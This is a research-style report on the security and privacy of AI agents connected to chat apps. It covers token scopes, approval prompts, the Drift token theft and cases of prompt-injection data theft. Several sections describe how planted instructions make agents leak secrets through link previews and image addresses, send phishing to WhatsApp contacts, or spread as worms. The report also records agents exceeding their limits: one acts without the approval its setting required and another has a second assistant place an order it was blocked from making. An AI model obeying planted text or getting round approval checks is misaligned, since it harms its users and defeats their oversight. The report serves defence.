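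The number of scopes is a poor guide to how much an agent can read. A user token with only the four history scopes would normally reach more of a company's messages than OpenClaw's 23 bot scopes, unless someone had added OpenClaw to every channel. The channels:history scope covers every public channel when granted to a user token, but only the public channels the bot has joined when granted to a bot token. Slack's *channels:history scope* page describes only channels that the app has been added to, so an administrator who looked up the scope could still underestimate the grant.

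In February, Slack (2026) replaced its single search scope for AI apps with separate scopes for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages. Only the public scope is required. An administrator and the user must both agree to the other three, and the user can withdraw consent later.

Slack also limits some searches by where the user makes them. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, a search from a public channel returns only public material, even if the user has let the app search private messages. A search from a private channel adds only that channel's messages. This resembles the audience rule that Kolhe argues for but is much cruder, because it depends on the type of channel rather than who is in it. A search from an outside app covers everything the user has consented to, since there is no Slack channel to protect.

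Slack's rate limits also affect how fast someone with a stolen token can copy a workspace's messages. Since May 2025, new commercial apps from outside Slack's Marketplace can fetch only 15 messages a minute from a channel's history. Marketplace apps and apps that a company builds for itself can make at least 50 requests a minute, each for up to 999 messages, which allows nearly 50,000 messages a minute. An OpenClaw owner who registers a private Slack app would presumably get the higher limit.

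### Access that grows and doesn't expire

The scopes on a Slack token can only increase. If someone approves an agent's access to files in May and to direct messages in June, the token carries both. Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* states that nobody can remove a scope from an existing token without revoking the whole token.

Developers often ask for more permissions as they add agent features. In March 2025, PagerDuty, which makes software for handling technical emergencies, added permission to read direct messages sent to its app, according to PagerDuty's *Slack Permission Changelog*. In December it added an optional permission to read files. Sentry, which tracks software errors, requires customers to accept new permissions before they can talk to its bot, according to Sentry's *Slack Permission Updates FAQ 2026* (2026). Customers who decline keep the old features,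 but if they uninstall the app, they have to accept the new permissions to reinstall it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this kind of growth scope creep. They examined 21 agents in production use as of April 2026 and found that people kept widening access by clicking "always allow" or approving a whole session, and that none of the agents had a systematic way to narrow it again. Users can narrow access themselves, but they have to remember what they approved.

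By default, Slack's tokens never expire. Developers can choose to rotate them, so that each access token lasts 12 hours and the app exchanges a single-use refresh token for the next one. A thief who copies an access token from a log can then use it for at most 12 hours. Rotation gives less protection against a thief inside the developer's own systems, which may store both the refresh token and the secret needed to use it. Slack's workflow tokens expire after 15 minutes or when their workflow step ends, whichever comes first. That would suit an agent with one short job, but not one that waits all day for messages.

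Revoking a token may not remove the agent. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, if an app rotates its tokens, revoking one leaves the app installed and able to receive new ones. Uninstalling the app revokes them all. Slack's documentation is less clear about what happens when the person who installed an agent leaves the company. *Tokens* states that an app with a bot token can stay installed after that person's account is closed, but the installation guide says that closing the account revokes a token. The guide is presumably describing user tokens. If so, a bot can easily remain installed after the only person who knew why it needed access has left.

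### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

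Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruders used Drift's tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to enter Salesforce accounts and count the customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each. They then exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services, which could let them into other systems. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They deleted their export jobs, but the logs remained. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

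Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). The number that lost data may be lower.

Salesforce answered the intruders' requests because they came with valid tokens, so the intruders didn't need to trick Drift's language model or impersonate one of its users. Expiry dates alone might not have stopped them, because they also stole refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News. Narrower grants would have reduced the damage. A website chat agent probably needs to look up only one customer at a time, but in one query that Google published, the intruders requested up to 10,000 support cases.

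Checking where requests came from would probably have helped too. Of the 20 internet addresses that Google linked to the theft, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Slack advises developers to accept a token only from a list of trusted addresses, and a similar rule at Salesforce would have rejected requests from Tor. Even when identity is the security perimeter, network location is a useful second check on someone who already has the right token.

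### What researchers have proposed

A better permission system would let people grant less without much work. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a University of Washington survey, compared 21 proposals for letting individual users set limits on their agents. They identified three main aims:

- Low effort for the user. Twelve proposals let people write rules in ordinary language, for example, or predict the rules from the task.
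- Formal specification. Eleven express the rules in a precise form, such as typed code or the labels used in information-flow control, so that it is clear what they allow.
- Deterministic enforcement. Twelve use ordinary code or the user's own decision to block forbidden actions, instead of asking a language model to judge each one.

None of the 21 systems fully combines low user effort, deterministic enforcement and formal rules. Of the twelve that require little effort, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal rules, but none has both. AC4A and Prudentia come closest. AC4A lets people write rules in ordinary language but does not fully define its formal part, and Prudentia prompts the user too often.

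Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is technically achievable, because several proposals already combine two. But if an owner writes "don't show clients anything confidential", a person or a model still has to turn "confidential" into a rule that ordinary code can check. If a model does it, the rule may be wrong, however strictly the code enforces it. Wang and colleagues report that one system's automatically written rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints.

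The proposals are a particularly poor fit for shared chats. GuardAgent is the only one that accounts for malicious users in a system that several people share. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, which people in a channel would need to do whenever someone joined or a project ended.

### What commercial agents ask

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic decisions they could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, whereas the ordinary mode would have asked first.

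Claude's settings were misleading. Each tool had three options: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The log is stronger evidence than this explanation, since a model can't necessarily report how the software around it works. A draft does little harm by itself. The larger problem is that users could turn off this hidden review of whether an action needs approval only by blocking the tool completely.

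Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, made folder access hard to revoke. New sessions didn't inherit access to a folder, but reopening an old session restored the access it had before. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently remove that access only through the operating system's controls, if it had suitable ones, or by uninstalling the app. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was more open about its automatic review, which was off by default, but users could turn it on only for all the tools in a session, not for individual ones.

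These trials tested closed products at a single point in time, and nobody seems to have repeated them since June. Users still had the same basic choice in September, when Codex offered modes called "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". In "Approve for me", a language model does the approving. Claude Tag's personal connectors offer a similar choice.

Some products now let a model approve actions, which also makes a conclusion that Wang and colleagues drew in the spring much weaker. Fifteen of the 21 production agents they studied asked for approval while running, and none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. They took this as strong evidence that human approval can't be replaced. But companies may have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build and make the user responsible for mistakes.

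### Approval by chat message

In Slack, OpenClaw marks a session as suspended while it waits for approval. An authorized user can respond by typing /approve with the request's ID and a decision. Someone reading the request on a phone may see a command they don't understand, without the email or web page that led the agent to propose it. They often can't tell whether the action stems from their own instructions.

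OpenClaw can ask for approval before every command, only when its rules don't already cover the command, or never. The /exec chat command can change this setting. OpenClaw presumably restricts /exec to people who can change its configuration, but an intruder in the owner's account would have that right and could turn off the approval requests instead of approving each dangerous command.

Even an honest owner may stop reading permission prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of them, and describe the people who answer them as "OK-button machines". Chat could plausibly make this worse, since the prompts arrive among ordinary messages and take only a few seconds to answer. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Michael and Roesner measured how carefully people read agents' prompts. Their evidence for fatigue comes from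 research on browser warnings and online privacy, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown.

The usual way to reduce permission prompts is to stop asking about actions the user has already approved, but this turns one decision into a standing permission. If an owner clicks "always allow" so that the agent can send a meeting reminder, the next email it sends under that permission could contain a customer list. A narrower option, such as "allow reminders to this group until Friday", would also reduce prompts and wouldn't cover the customer list, but the software would have to recognise reminders reliably.

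Approvals can fail even when the owner reads them carefully. Li and colleagues list approval bypasses as one of their six categories of OpenClaw vulnerability, so the command a person approves may not be the one that runs.

### How much do approvals restrict an agent?

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured what approval settings change in three programming agents. They listed 599 things an agent might do, such as deleting a file outside its workspace or reading a file of passwords. For each one, they worked out the smallest group of participants that could make it happen. A participant could be the agent, its user or another model that reviews its actions. They then calculated two scores:

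System authority = outcomes the system can achieve / 599

Authority separation = average size of the smallest group needed for each achievable outcome

When Codex asks for approval, it can achieve 597 of the 599 outcomes. It can achieve 318 of them, more than half the full list, without asking and needs the user for the other 279, so its authority separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47. In Full Access mode, it can achieve all 599 alone and the score falls to 1. Turning off approvals therefore adds only two outcomes but removes the user's veto over 279.

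The name of a setting can be misleading. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has a Plan mode that restricts ordinary file editing but still lets the agent run commands, which can also edit files. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode, all without the user's involvement. In Google's Gemini CLI, Plan mode removes access to the command line, and the agent can achieve only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode.

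These scores measure what is possible, not how well anyone reviews it. A user who reads every request, a user who taps "yes" without looking, and a model that reviews requests all count the same. The 599 outcomes also carry equal weight, though most people would worry more about a leaked password file than a misplaced document.

AuthorityLens doesn't measure how far an agent's access exceeds what its task requires. Doing so would require a list of the outcomes each task needs, which could be compared with the outcomes the agent can achieve. MiniScope, one of the proposals in the University of Washington survey, is meant to calculate the smallest set of privileges a task needs. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of needed and actual access for agents that people run from chat apps.

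Before installing an agent in Slack, an owner can roughly compare, by hand, the scopes it requests with the work it will do. An agent that will only answer questions in one channel has little use for OpenClaw's scopes for pinning messages or starting group conversations. Removing them from the request may disable some features, but it is easier than removing them later, which would require revoking the token and reinstalling the agent.

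## How can an attacker get data out through a messaging integration?

Scopes and approval prompts limit what data an agent can read. An attacker can steal the data it can read, without its token or its owner's account, by getting the agent to send it to them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to send data out. Li and colleagues' test for an authorization bypass uses nearly the same three conditions.

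Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, advises users never to combine all three ingredients, because nobody knows how to reliably stop a language model from following planted instructions.

### A chat connection supplies all three

Chats hold a lot of private data, such as passwords and salary discussions. They also contain text from anyone who can write in them, and that text can carry instructions to an agent. Even if nobody else can write in the chat, the emails, web pages, attachments and logs the agent reads can also carry instructions, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns.

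An attacker can also use the chat connection to get data out. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the tool for sending messages can by default write to other conversations and other chat apps. Less obviously, an agent can leak data through a link or an image in an ordinary reply to its owner.

An agent without private data isn't much use, and an agent that reads other people's messages can't avoid untrusted text, so companies have mostly concentrated on stopping data from getting out. Willison listed 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which researchers had shown this kind of theft in real products. He reports that the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken.

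### Slack AI and EchoLeak

Two of the cases on Willison's list involved workplace assistants. Slack AI answers questions from the messages a user is allowed to search. In August 2024, researchers showed that anyone with an account in a workspace could post an instruction in a public channel that changed Slack AI's answers to colleagues. If a colleague later asked for a key they had stored in a private channel, the answer could include a link with the key hidden in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. Slack first said that searching public channels was intended behaviour, then deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

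Slack AI applied the permissions correctly, because the colleague was allowed to read both the public message and the private one. The harm came from giving both messages to the same model.

EchoLeak, an attack that the security firm Aim Security reported in June 2025, required no click from the victim. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents and write an answer that included an image address containing internal data. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out with the request. Microsoft had restricted which sites could supply images, but the request went through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

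### How a link preview leaks data

Many chat apps also load addresses automatically to make link previews. When someone posts a link, the app visits the page and shows its title and picture below the message. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the site's operator can read that text in the log of visits.

Suppose an owner uses OpenClaw through Telegram and asks it to summarise a supplier's web page:

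1. An attacker has planted an instruction in the page.
2. The adapter checks the owner's account number, which is correct, and passes on the request.
3. The model reads the page and follows the instruction. It writes a link to the attacker's site and puts private data, such as a password from earlier in the conversation, into the address.
4. The agent posts its reply, and Telegram fetches the link to make a preview.
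5. The attacker reads the password in the site's log.

The owner may not have picked up the phone yet, and deleting the message afterwards doesn't help. With previews off, the attacker would still need the owner to click the link.

The reply went to a private chat with one person in it, so an audience rule would have allowed it. But the preview also sends a request to any site the message links to, and the site's operator can read any data in that request.

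### From a warning in 2023 to a test in 2026

Security researcher Johann Rehberger included link previews in a 2023 list of threats to chatbots. In August 2024, he gave a working example in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He posted a link through a Slack app and found a visit from Slack's preview program in the site's log. According to Slack's documentation at the time, Slack previewed all links by default, whether a person or an app had posted them. Willison (2024), who had been writing about prompt injection for two years, said this route was new to him and noted that Discord fetches links too.

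The warning doesn't seem to have changed the defaults much. In February 2026 the security firm PromptArmor set up a public website where people could test their own agents. According to the firm's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, the site recorded each preview request and any data that came with it. Testers could then report which combinations of agent and app had produced a request and which had not.

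OpenClaw on Telegram leaked data in its default configuration. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports leaks in Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and in Slack with certain bots. PromptArmor also charted the combinations that testers reported as safe.

Volunteers supplied these results, so they don't measure how often each combination leaks. A combination may have produced many reports because it leaks or because a lot of people use it. Reports that a combination is safe are even weaker evidence, since the tester may have turned off link previews and forgotten. The test also covered only the last two steps of the attack. It checked whether an app would fetch a link that an agent had written, but not how easily an outsider could get the agent to write one.

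### Who can stop it?

| Fix | Who has to apply it | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn off previews for OpenClaw on Telegram | The owner, with one line in the configuration file | Previews on |
| Turn off previews for a Slack app's messages | The app's developer, in each message the app sends | Previews on, as of August 2024 |
| Let people turn off previews in one chat or channel | The messaging company | None; PromptArmor proposed it |
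| Load an address automatically only if it is already public | The company that runs the agent | Built into ChatGPT |
| Limit the sites an agent can contact | The owner or administrator | Varies by agent |

Turning previews off is the least disruptive of these fixes, because the owner loses only a title and a small picture. Yet OpenClaw's *Telegram* still lists previews as on by default, even though PromptArmor named that combination in February and published the setting that fixes it. Owners have to know about the problem to look for the setting. In Slack, someone who only uses an app can't change how its developer sends messages.

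PromptArmor thinks messaging companies should offer controls for link previews, and agent developers should use them or let users choose. That seems right, but agent developers could act without waiting for them by turning previews off by default on platforms that already allow it, such as Telegram and Slack.

### Restricting where an agent can connect

An administrator can also limit which hosts an agent may contact, meaning named computers or services on the internet, such as example.com. Claude Tag, for example, blocks any destination that no rule allows. This kind of restriction stops the model itself from opening the attacker's site.

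A list of permitted hosts wouldn't stop the Telegram leak, however. The agent's computer connects only to Telegram, which has to be on the list for the agent to reply. Telegram's servers then contact the attacker's site, outside the owner's control. To block this, the software would also have to check the links in outgoing messages against the list. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can read a message, so one of them has to fetch the link instead of the app's servers. If that device is the agent's own computer, an ordinary host restriction can work.

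Lists of trusted hosts have other weaknesses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list in a similar way. OpenAI adds that a very strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

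OpenAI therefore checks the whole address. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if that exact address is in OpenAI's index of public web pages, which is compiled without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides. An address made up to carry a user's password is very unlikely to be in the index. OpenAI presents this only as protection against one kind of unnoticed leak, since a page in the index can still contain false information or planted instructions. The same check would work well for link previews. A chat app could preview a news article whose address is in the index and leave unlisted addresses as plain text.

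An owner can also remove a host restriction while trying to tighten it. When outside programs give OpenClaw files and images by web address, it treats an empty list of permitted hosts as no restriction, so clearing the list doesn't block every host. This can mislead owners because an empty list of permitted groups does block every group.

Blocking one exfiltration route may leave others open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's office software. The attack sent project tickets and internal documents to the attacker's logs despite organisation-wide controls on web search.

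### A message from the agent to its own user

Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works with the user's own permissions, sent messages to that user without asking for approval, and users couldn't change this. Microsoft's documentation stated that the agent asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows that the exemption for messages to oneself was unsafe, even though such a message goes to nobody else. Microsoft 365 can create download links that work for anyone who has them. A planted instruction made the agent collect such links for the user's recent files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

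The instruction took up five lines of an 81-line skill that the user had uploaded, and it worked in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked more documents than the automatic setting, which switched between Opus 4.7 and a smaller model, because it searched for recent work more thoroughly. Cowork's activity record didn't show the content of the message, so a careful user would have had little to inspect.

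Administrators can reduce the damage by blocking downloads of sensitive files, but this also stops people from printing those files or opening them in Word, which is a serious drawback in most offices. Requiring approval for messages to oneself would be less disruptive, although users would have to recognise a bad image address. A better solution would be for Teams not to load outside images in messages that an agent has written. Willison (2026), commenting on the case in May, called preventing this kind of leak the biggest challenge in designing agents.

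### Messages as the way in

In the cases so far, data left through the chat or the workplace assistant, while the planted text usually came from elsewhere. The planted text can also arrive in a chat message. On Android phones, Google's assistant Gemini can read out a user's notifications, which contain text from anyone who can message the phone. In *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the security firm SafeBreach describes how it used these notifications to reach Gemini through messaging apps, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and SMS.

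The attacks depended on the user asking Gemini to check notifications, which people tend to do when they can't look at the screen, such as while driving. SafeBreach could then make Gemini open windows in a connected home or start a video call that showed the user. It could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages.

The result most relevant to identity required no tools. Gemini could announce a message from the user's manager that the manager had never written. The messaging app had recorded the true sender, but that information was lost when the notification became part of the model's input, so the third condition failed. In this case the user was misled about the source, and had no reason to doubt a familiar name read out by their own assistant.

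Google had already strengthened Gemini after an earlier SafeBreach attack through calendar invitations. One of the new defences seems to have checked whether the user had agreed to an action, but SafeBreach found ways to make a user's "yes" count as consent to something they hadn't understood. The firm reported its findings in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier, a program that judges whether content looks malicious, stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence that anyone had used them on real victims. The fix may well hold against these particular messages, but someone may find a way round it, as SafeBreach did with the previous one.

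### Atlas and the WhatsApp contacts

Atlas was OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. For *Grand Theft Atlas*, researchers at the security vendor Zenity Labs planted a comment under a public post on X and had a test user ask Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there. The comment led Atlas to a site with further instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser, where the user was already logged in, and sent a phishing message to every contact.

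The Indian Express (2026), which covered the presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, reports that the researchers exploited no flaw in WhatsApp and didn't break its encryption. They didn't need to, because the browser held a valid session for the account. Each contact received a message from the correct number, so the message would also have passed the allowlist of any personal agent that trusted that number.

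Zenity Labs considered Atlas the best protected browser of its kind that it had tested. But most of Atlas's defences relied on a model to judge whether something looked dangerous, and the researchers got past every one they met on the way to WhatsApp. In a second experiment, a limit written in ordinary code did stop Atlas from pressing the final button to buy something on Amazon. Atlas then asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order, which it did. The agent at Anthropic that got another agent to write code got around its limits in much the same way, although nobody had attacked it.

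Zenity Labs reported the attacks in January 2026 and later wrote that there was no patch, because such a browser is meant to read content and act on it. OpenAI told reporters that it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue. Both statements can be true if the update blocked the attack as demonstrated but left the underlying weakness. OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August but said the protections also cover the browsing features of its new ChatGPT app, so the question of whether the weakness remains applies to that app too.

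### How often do planted instructions work?

OpenClaw puts markers around text from outside sources so the model can tell an email from an instruction. It also removes strings that some models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. Both measures help with the third condition, but the markers only work if the model doesn't follow instructions inside them.

Newer models are better at resisting these attacks. OpenClaw cites a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models exist now.

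Even a 0.5% success rate matters because an attacker can send more emails at almost no cost. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a spam filter would probably stop many of them. But the contest counted an attack only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. An attacker who uses link previews doesn't need the agent to hide anything, because the data is gone before the user reads the message.

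OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences when people adapt their attacks to the target. PromptArmor's five successes in five attempts are consistent with those rates, even though Opus 4.7 is a later model than the one that did so well in the contest. An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, so it is more likely to follow text planted there than text in a stranger's email.

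OpenClaw advises owners not to rely on the model alone and suggests a separate reader agent that has no tools and summarises untrusted material for the main agent. A planted instruction then can't make the reader agent do anything directly. Owners have to set this up themselves. They also have to restrict which agents can message each other, because OpenClaw allows every pair by default.

### Worms that spread through shared channels

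However, a summary may not remove the danger. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used language models to write planted text that still worked after another model had summarised or paraphrased it. They were studying worms, which copy themselves from one system to another without human help.

Zha and Wang's worm consisted of ordinary text. An agent read it in a shared channel and saved some version of it in a file, such as a list of pending tasks. The agent's software later loaded that file on a schedule, and the model treated the text as an instruction and posted it where other agents could read it. One message from an account without special rights was enough to start the process. The worm worked on three open-source agent frameworks that connect to apps such as Slack and Telegram, and spread from one framework to another in a chain of three. Zha and Wang withheld the names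 of the frameworks while the developers worked on fixes.

They also changed the permissions of agents on one framework to see which ones the worm needed:

| Permissions | Does the text persist? | Does it spread? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No writing to files | No | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No |

Only the minimal setting blocked both, and it also stopped the agents from doing their normal work. The worm used only permissions that the agents needed anyway, so narrower grants reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

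All of this happened in isolated test systems. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the planted text every time, but they were small and already old by May 2026. A current model might resist much more often. Zha and Wang warn that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if the agents check their files often, but they are extrapolating from chains of three agents.

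Their defence, RTW-A, depends on the order of events. Let W be the writing of outside text to a file f, R the later loading of that file into the model, and A a high-risk action such as sending a message or running a command. A worm needs all three in sequence:

W(f) → R(f) → A

RTW-A breaks the sequence in two places. If a file contains outside text, the software won't load it into a model that still has high-risk permissions. Once the model has read something from outside, such as a new chat message, the software withholds those permissions. Two further rules stop the agent from changing its basic configuration and from saving free-form summaries as trusted memory.

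Zha and Wang prove that no worm of this kind can complete the sequence. The proof assumes that the software controls every such file load and treats everything the model writes after reading outside text as outside text too. In tests on one framework, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and the agents could still do ordinary work. They have not yet published how much it slows an agent down.

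RTW-A could make a chat agent much less useful. An agent that reads a busy channel takes in outside text all day, and it would lose its high-risk permissions until some check outside the model cleared it. Software could reduce this problem by using the sender's account number to trust only messages from the owner. But a web page that the owner pasted into the chat would then be trusted too.

### Has anyone used these attacks?

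Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, on test systems or their own accounts. No public report seems to describe a criminal using a link preview or a chat message to steal data through someone's agent. Criminals have attacked agents in other ways. Zenity (2026) found an active campaign, hidden in agent skills, to steal passwords and keys, and the intruders who broke into Salesforce accounts used tokens stolen from Drift's owner.

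The lack of reports is only weakly reassuring, because a leak through a preview leaves few traces. The request to the attacker's site comes from the chat app's servers, which fetch huge numbers of links every day, and the owner's logs show a normal reply to a normal question. The best way for an owner to check is to search the agent's old messages, if nobody has deleted them, for links to unfamiliar sites with long strings of text in the address.

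## What does an agent that reads private chats expose without any attack?

An agent can take private messages out of a conversation while doing exactly what its user asked. One example is the ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages, which OpenAI released on 20 August 2026. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), it can read, search, draft and send iMessage, SMS and RCS (the newer standard replacing SMS) messages on Macs with Apple's own chips. The plugin works in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, but not in regular ChatGPT chats. Users can't give ChatGPT orders by texting it, so the agent uses the chats as a source of information and a way to message other people.

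### Where one message goes

Suppose Maya tells her friend Tom over iMessage that she is being treated for depression and may leave her job. A week later, Tom asks ChatGPT which friends he still owes a reply.

1. Maya's phone encrypted the message and Tom's devices decrypted it. Apple could not read it on the way.
2. The Messages app on Tom's Mac keeps a copy on the disk, which other programs can read if Tom gives them permission.
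3. The plugin searches those messages and adds Maya's text to the material for Tom's request.
4. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, so any text the model reads has to go there.
5. The answer, and possibly Maya's words, stay in the history of the task.
6. If Tom has turned on ChatGPT's Memory feature, it may save a fact about Maya and use it in a later answer about something else.

End-to-end encryption protects a message only until it is delivered. According to Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, the security and privacy specialist Paul Walsh accepts that the plugin doesn't break the encryption itself. He argues that it still defeats the purpose, because another company's software can read the message once it has arrived. Both points are right. Encryption stops the phone network and Apple from reading a message, but it has never controlled what Tom does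 with a message he has received.

OpenAI says its Messages plugin runs locally, doesn't index the user's message history, and reads messages only when a request calls for them. "Locally" is ambiguous because the search, the storage and the model could each be on the Mac or elsewhere, and OpenAI's assurances cover only the search and the storage. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* criticizes the release notes for not specifying which parts of a conversation OpenAI sends off the Mac for the model to process.

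Even specialists have been confused about how OpenAI processes the data. Holland & Hart's law firm note, *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, takes OpenAI to mean that processing is also local by default. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* carries a correction because its first version misdescribed the processing.

### Storage, training and memory

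OpenAI has changed its description of where it keeps the text. In July, it wrote that ChatGPT Work threads on the desktop remain on that computer. Willison (2026) quoted that passage as an unsuccessful attempt at clarity. In August, OpenAI told Sataua that the desktop app stores conversations on the Mac by default. It said content from Messages would reach cloud storage only if the user chose to keep the conversation there, and could then also inform memories stored in the cloud.

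By December, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* warned that messages and task context may end up in the cloud even when the work runs on the user's computer. The page doesn't mention the plugin, and "messages" seems to mean what the user types to ChatGPT. But texts the plugin retrieves for a task would presumably be part of the task context. Anyone who installed the plugin because of the August assurances has reason to check the current settings.

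It is also unclear whether OpenAI trains its models on these texts. Proton, a privacy company that sells a rival assistant, warns that OpenAI can train on texts that pass through the plugin. It reports that training is on by default for personal accounts, including paid ones, and off for business accounts. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the training setting on personal plans applies to "eligible" conversation content, and extra restrictions exclude data from some connected sources. That page covers connected apps in general, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether texts from Apple Messages are eligible. Tom can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone".

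The protection also depends on which route the text takes. Under Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI may not train on requests made through Apple's ChatGPT extension without a ChatGPT account. If the user signs in, ChatGPT's own settings apply instead. Maya's message could therefore be protected differently depending on how Tom asks his question, and she would not know which route he had used.

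Removing access later doesn't undo this exposure. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't delete existing chats, saved files or memories, so the user has to delete each of them separately. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*, Codex's screen-reading feature, Chronicle, sends screenshots to OpenAI's servers, which don't keep them after processing. The memories that Codex writes from these screenshots stay on the Mac indefinitely as unencrypted text files. If a private chat was on the screen, its contents could remain in one of these files after the original message had disappeared.

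### The people who never agreed

Tom has to give permission several times. In *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns*, Gurman describes a permissions screen in ChatGPT followed by changes to the Mac's own settings. These changes include granting Full Disk Access, access to the names in the user's contacts, and access to tools for controlling other apps. Maya sees none of these screens, and nobody tells her about them afterwards.

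Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, finds the comparison a little too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. That addresses the objection for Tom, but it doesn't help Maya. Richardson still thinks the plugin brings significant risk to a channel that people have treated as secure.

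The Freedom of the Press Foundation regards this mainly as a problem of trust between people. Tom could always have taken a screenshot of Maya's message and stored it anywhere, and encryption, including Signal's, never prevented that. But someone taking a screenshot chooses a particular message, whereas Tom's question about unanswered texts could pull in Maya's diagnosis without him thinking about it. The plugin can also summarise whom he talks to and what about, which would take him days with screenshots.

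Group chats make it much harder to know who has let an agent in. If each member had a 10% chance of using such a plugin, independently of the others, a group of twelve would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of including at least one person who uses it. The 10% is an illustration, since OpenAI has published no usage figure for the plugin.

The law firm Holland & Hart warns that a client who uses the plugin could make it harder to claim that their messages with a lawyer are confidential. The law is unsettled, and the firm thinks confidentiality may depend on whether the plugin processed those messages, whether their content left the client's device, and whether the client treated them as confidential. A lawyer can't control a client's Mac, so the firm advises lawyers to discuss such tools with clients and keep highly sensitive matters out of text messages.

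The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives Maya limited help against Tom. It exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, which would normally include asking about unanswered texts. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the tools, so OpenAI still has duties towards the people whose messages it processes. If Tom used the plugin for his job, he and his employer probably couldn't rely on the exemption either.

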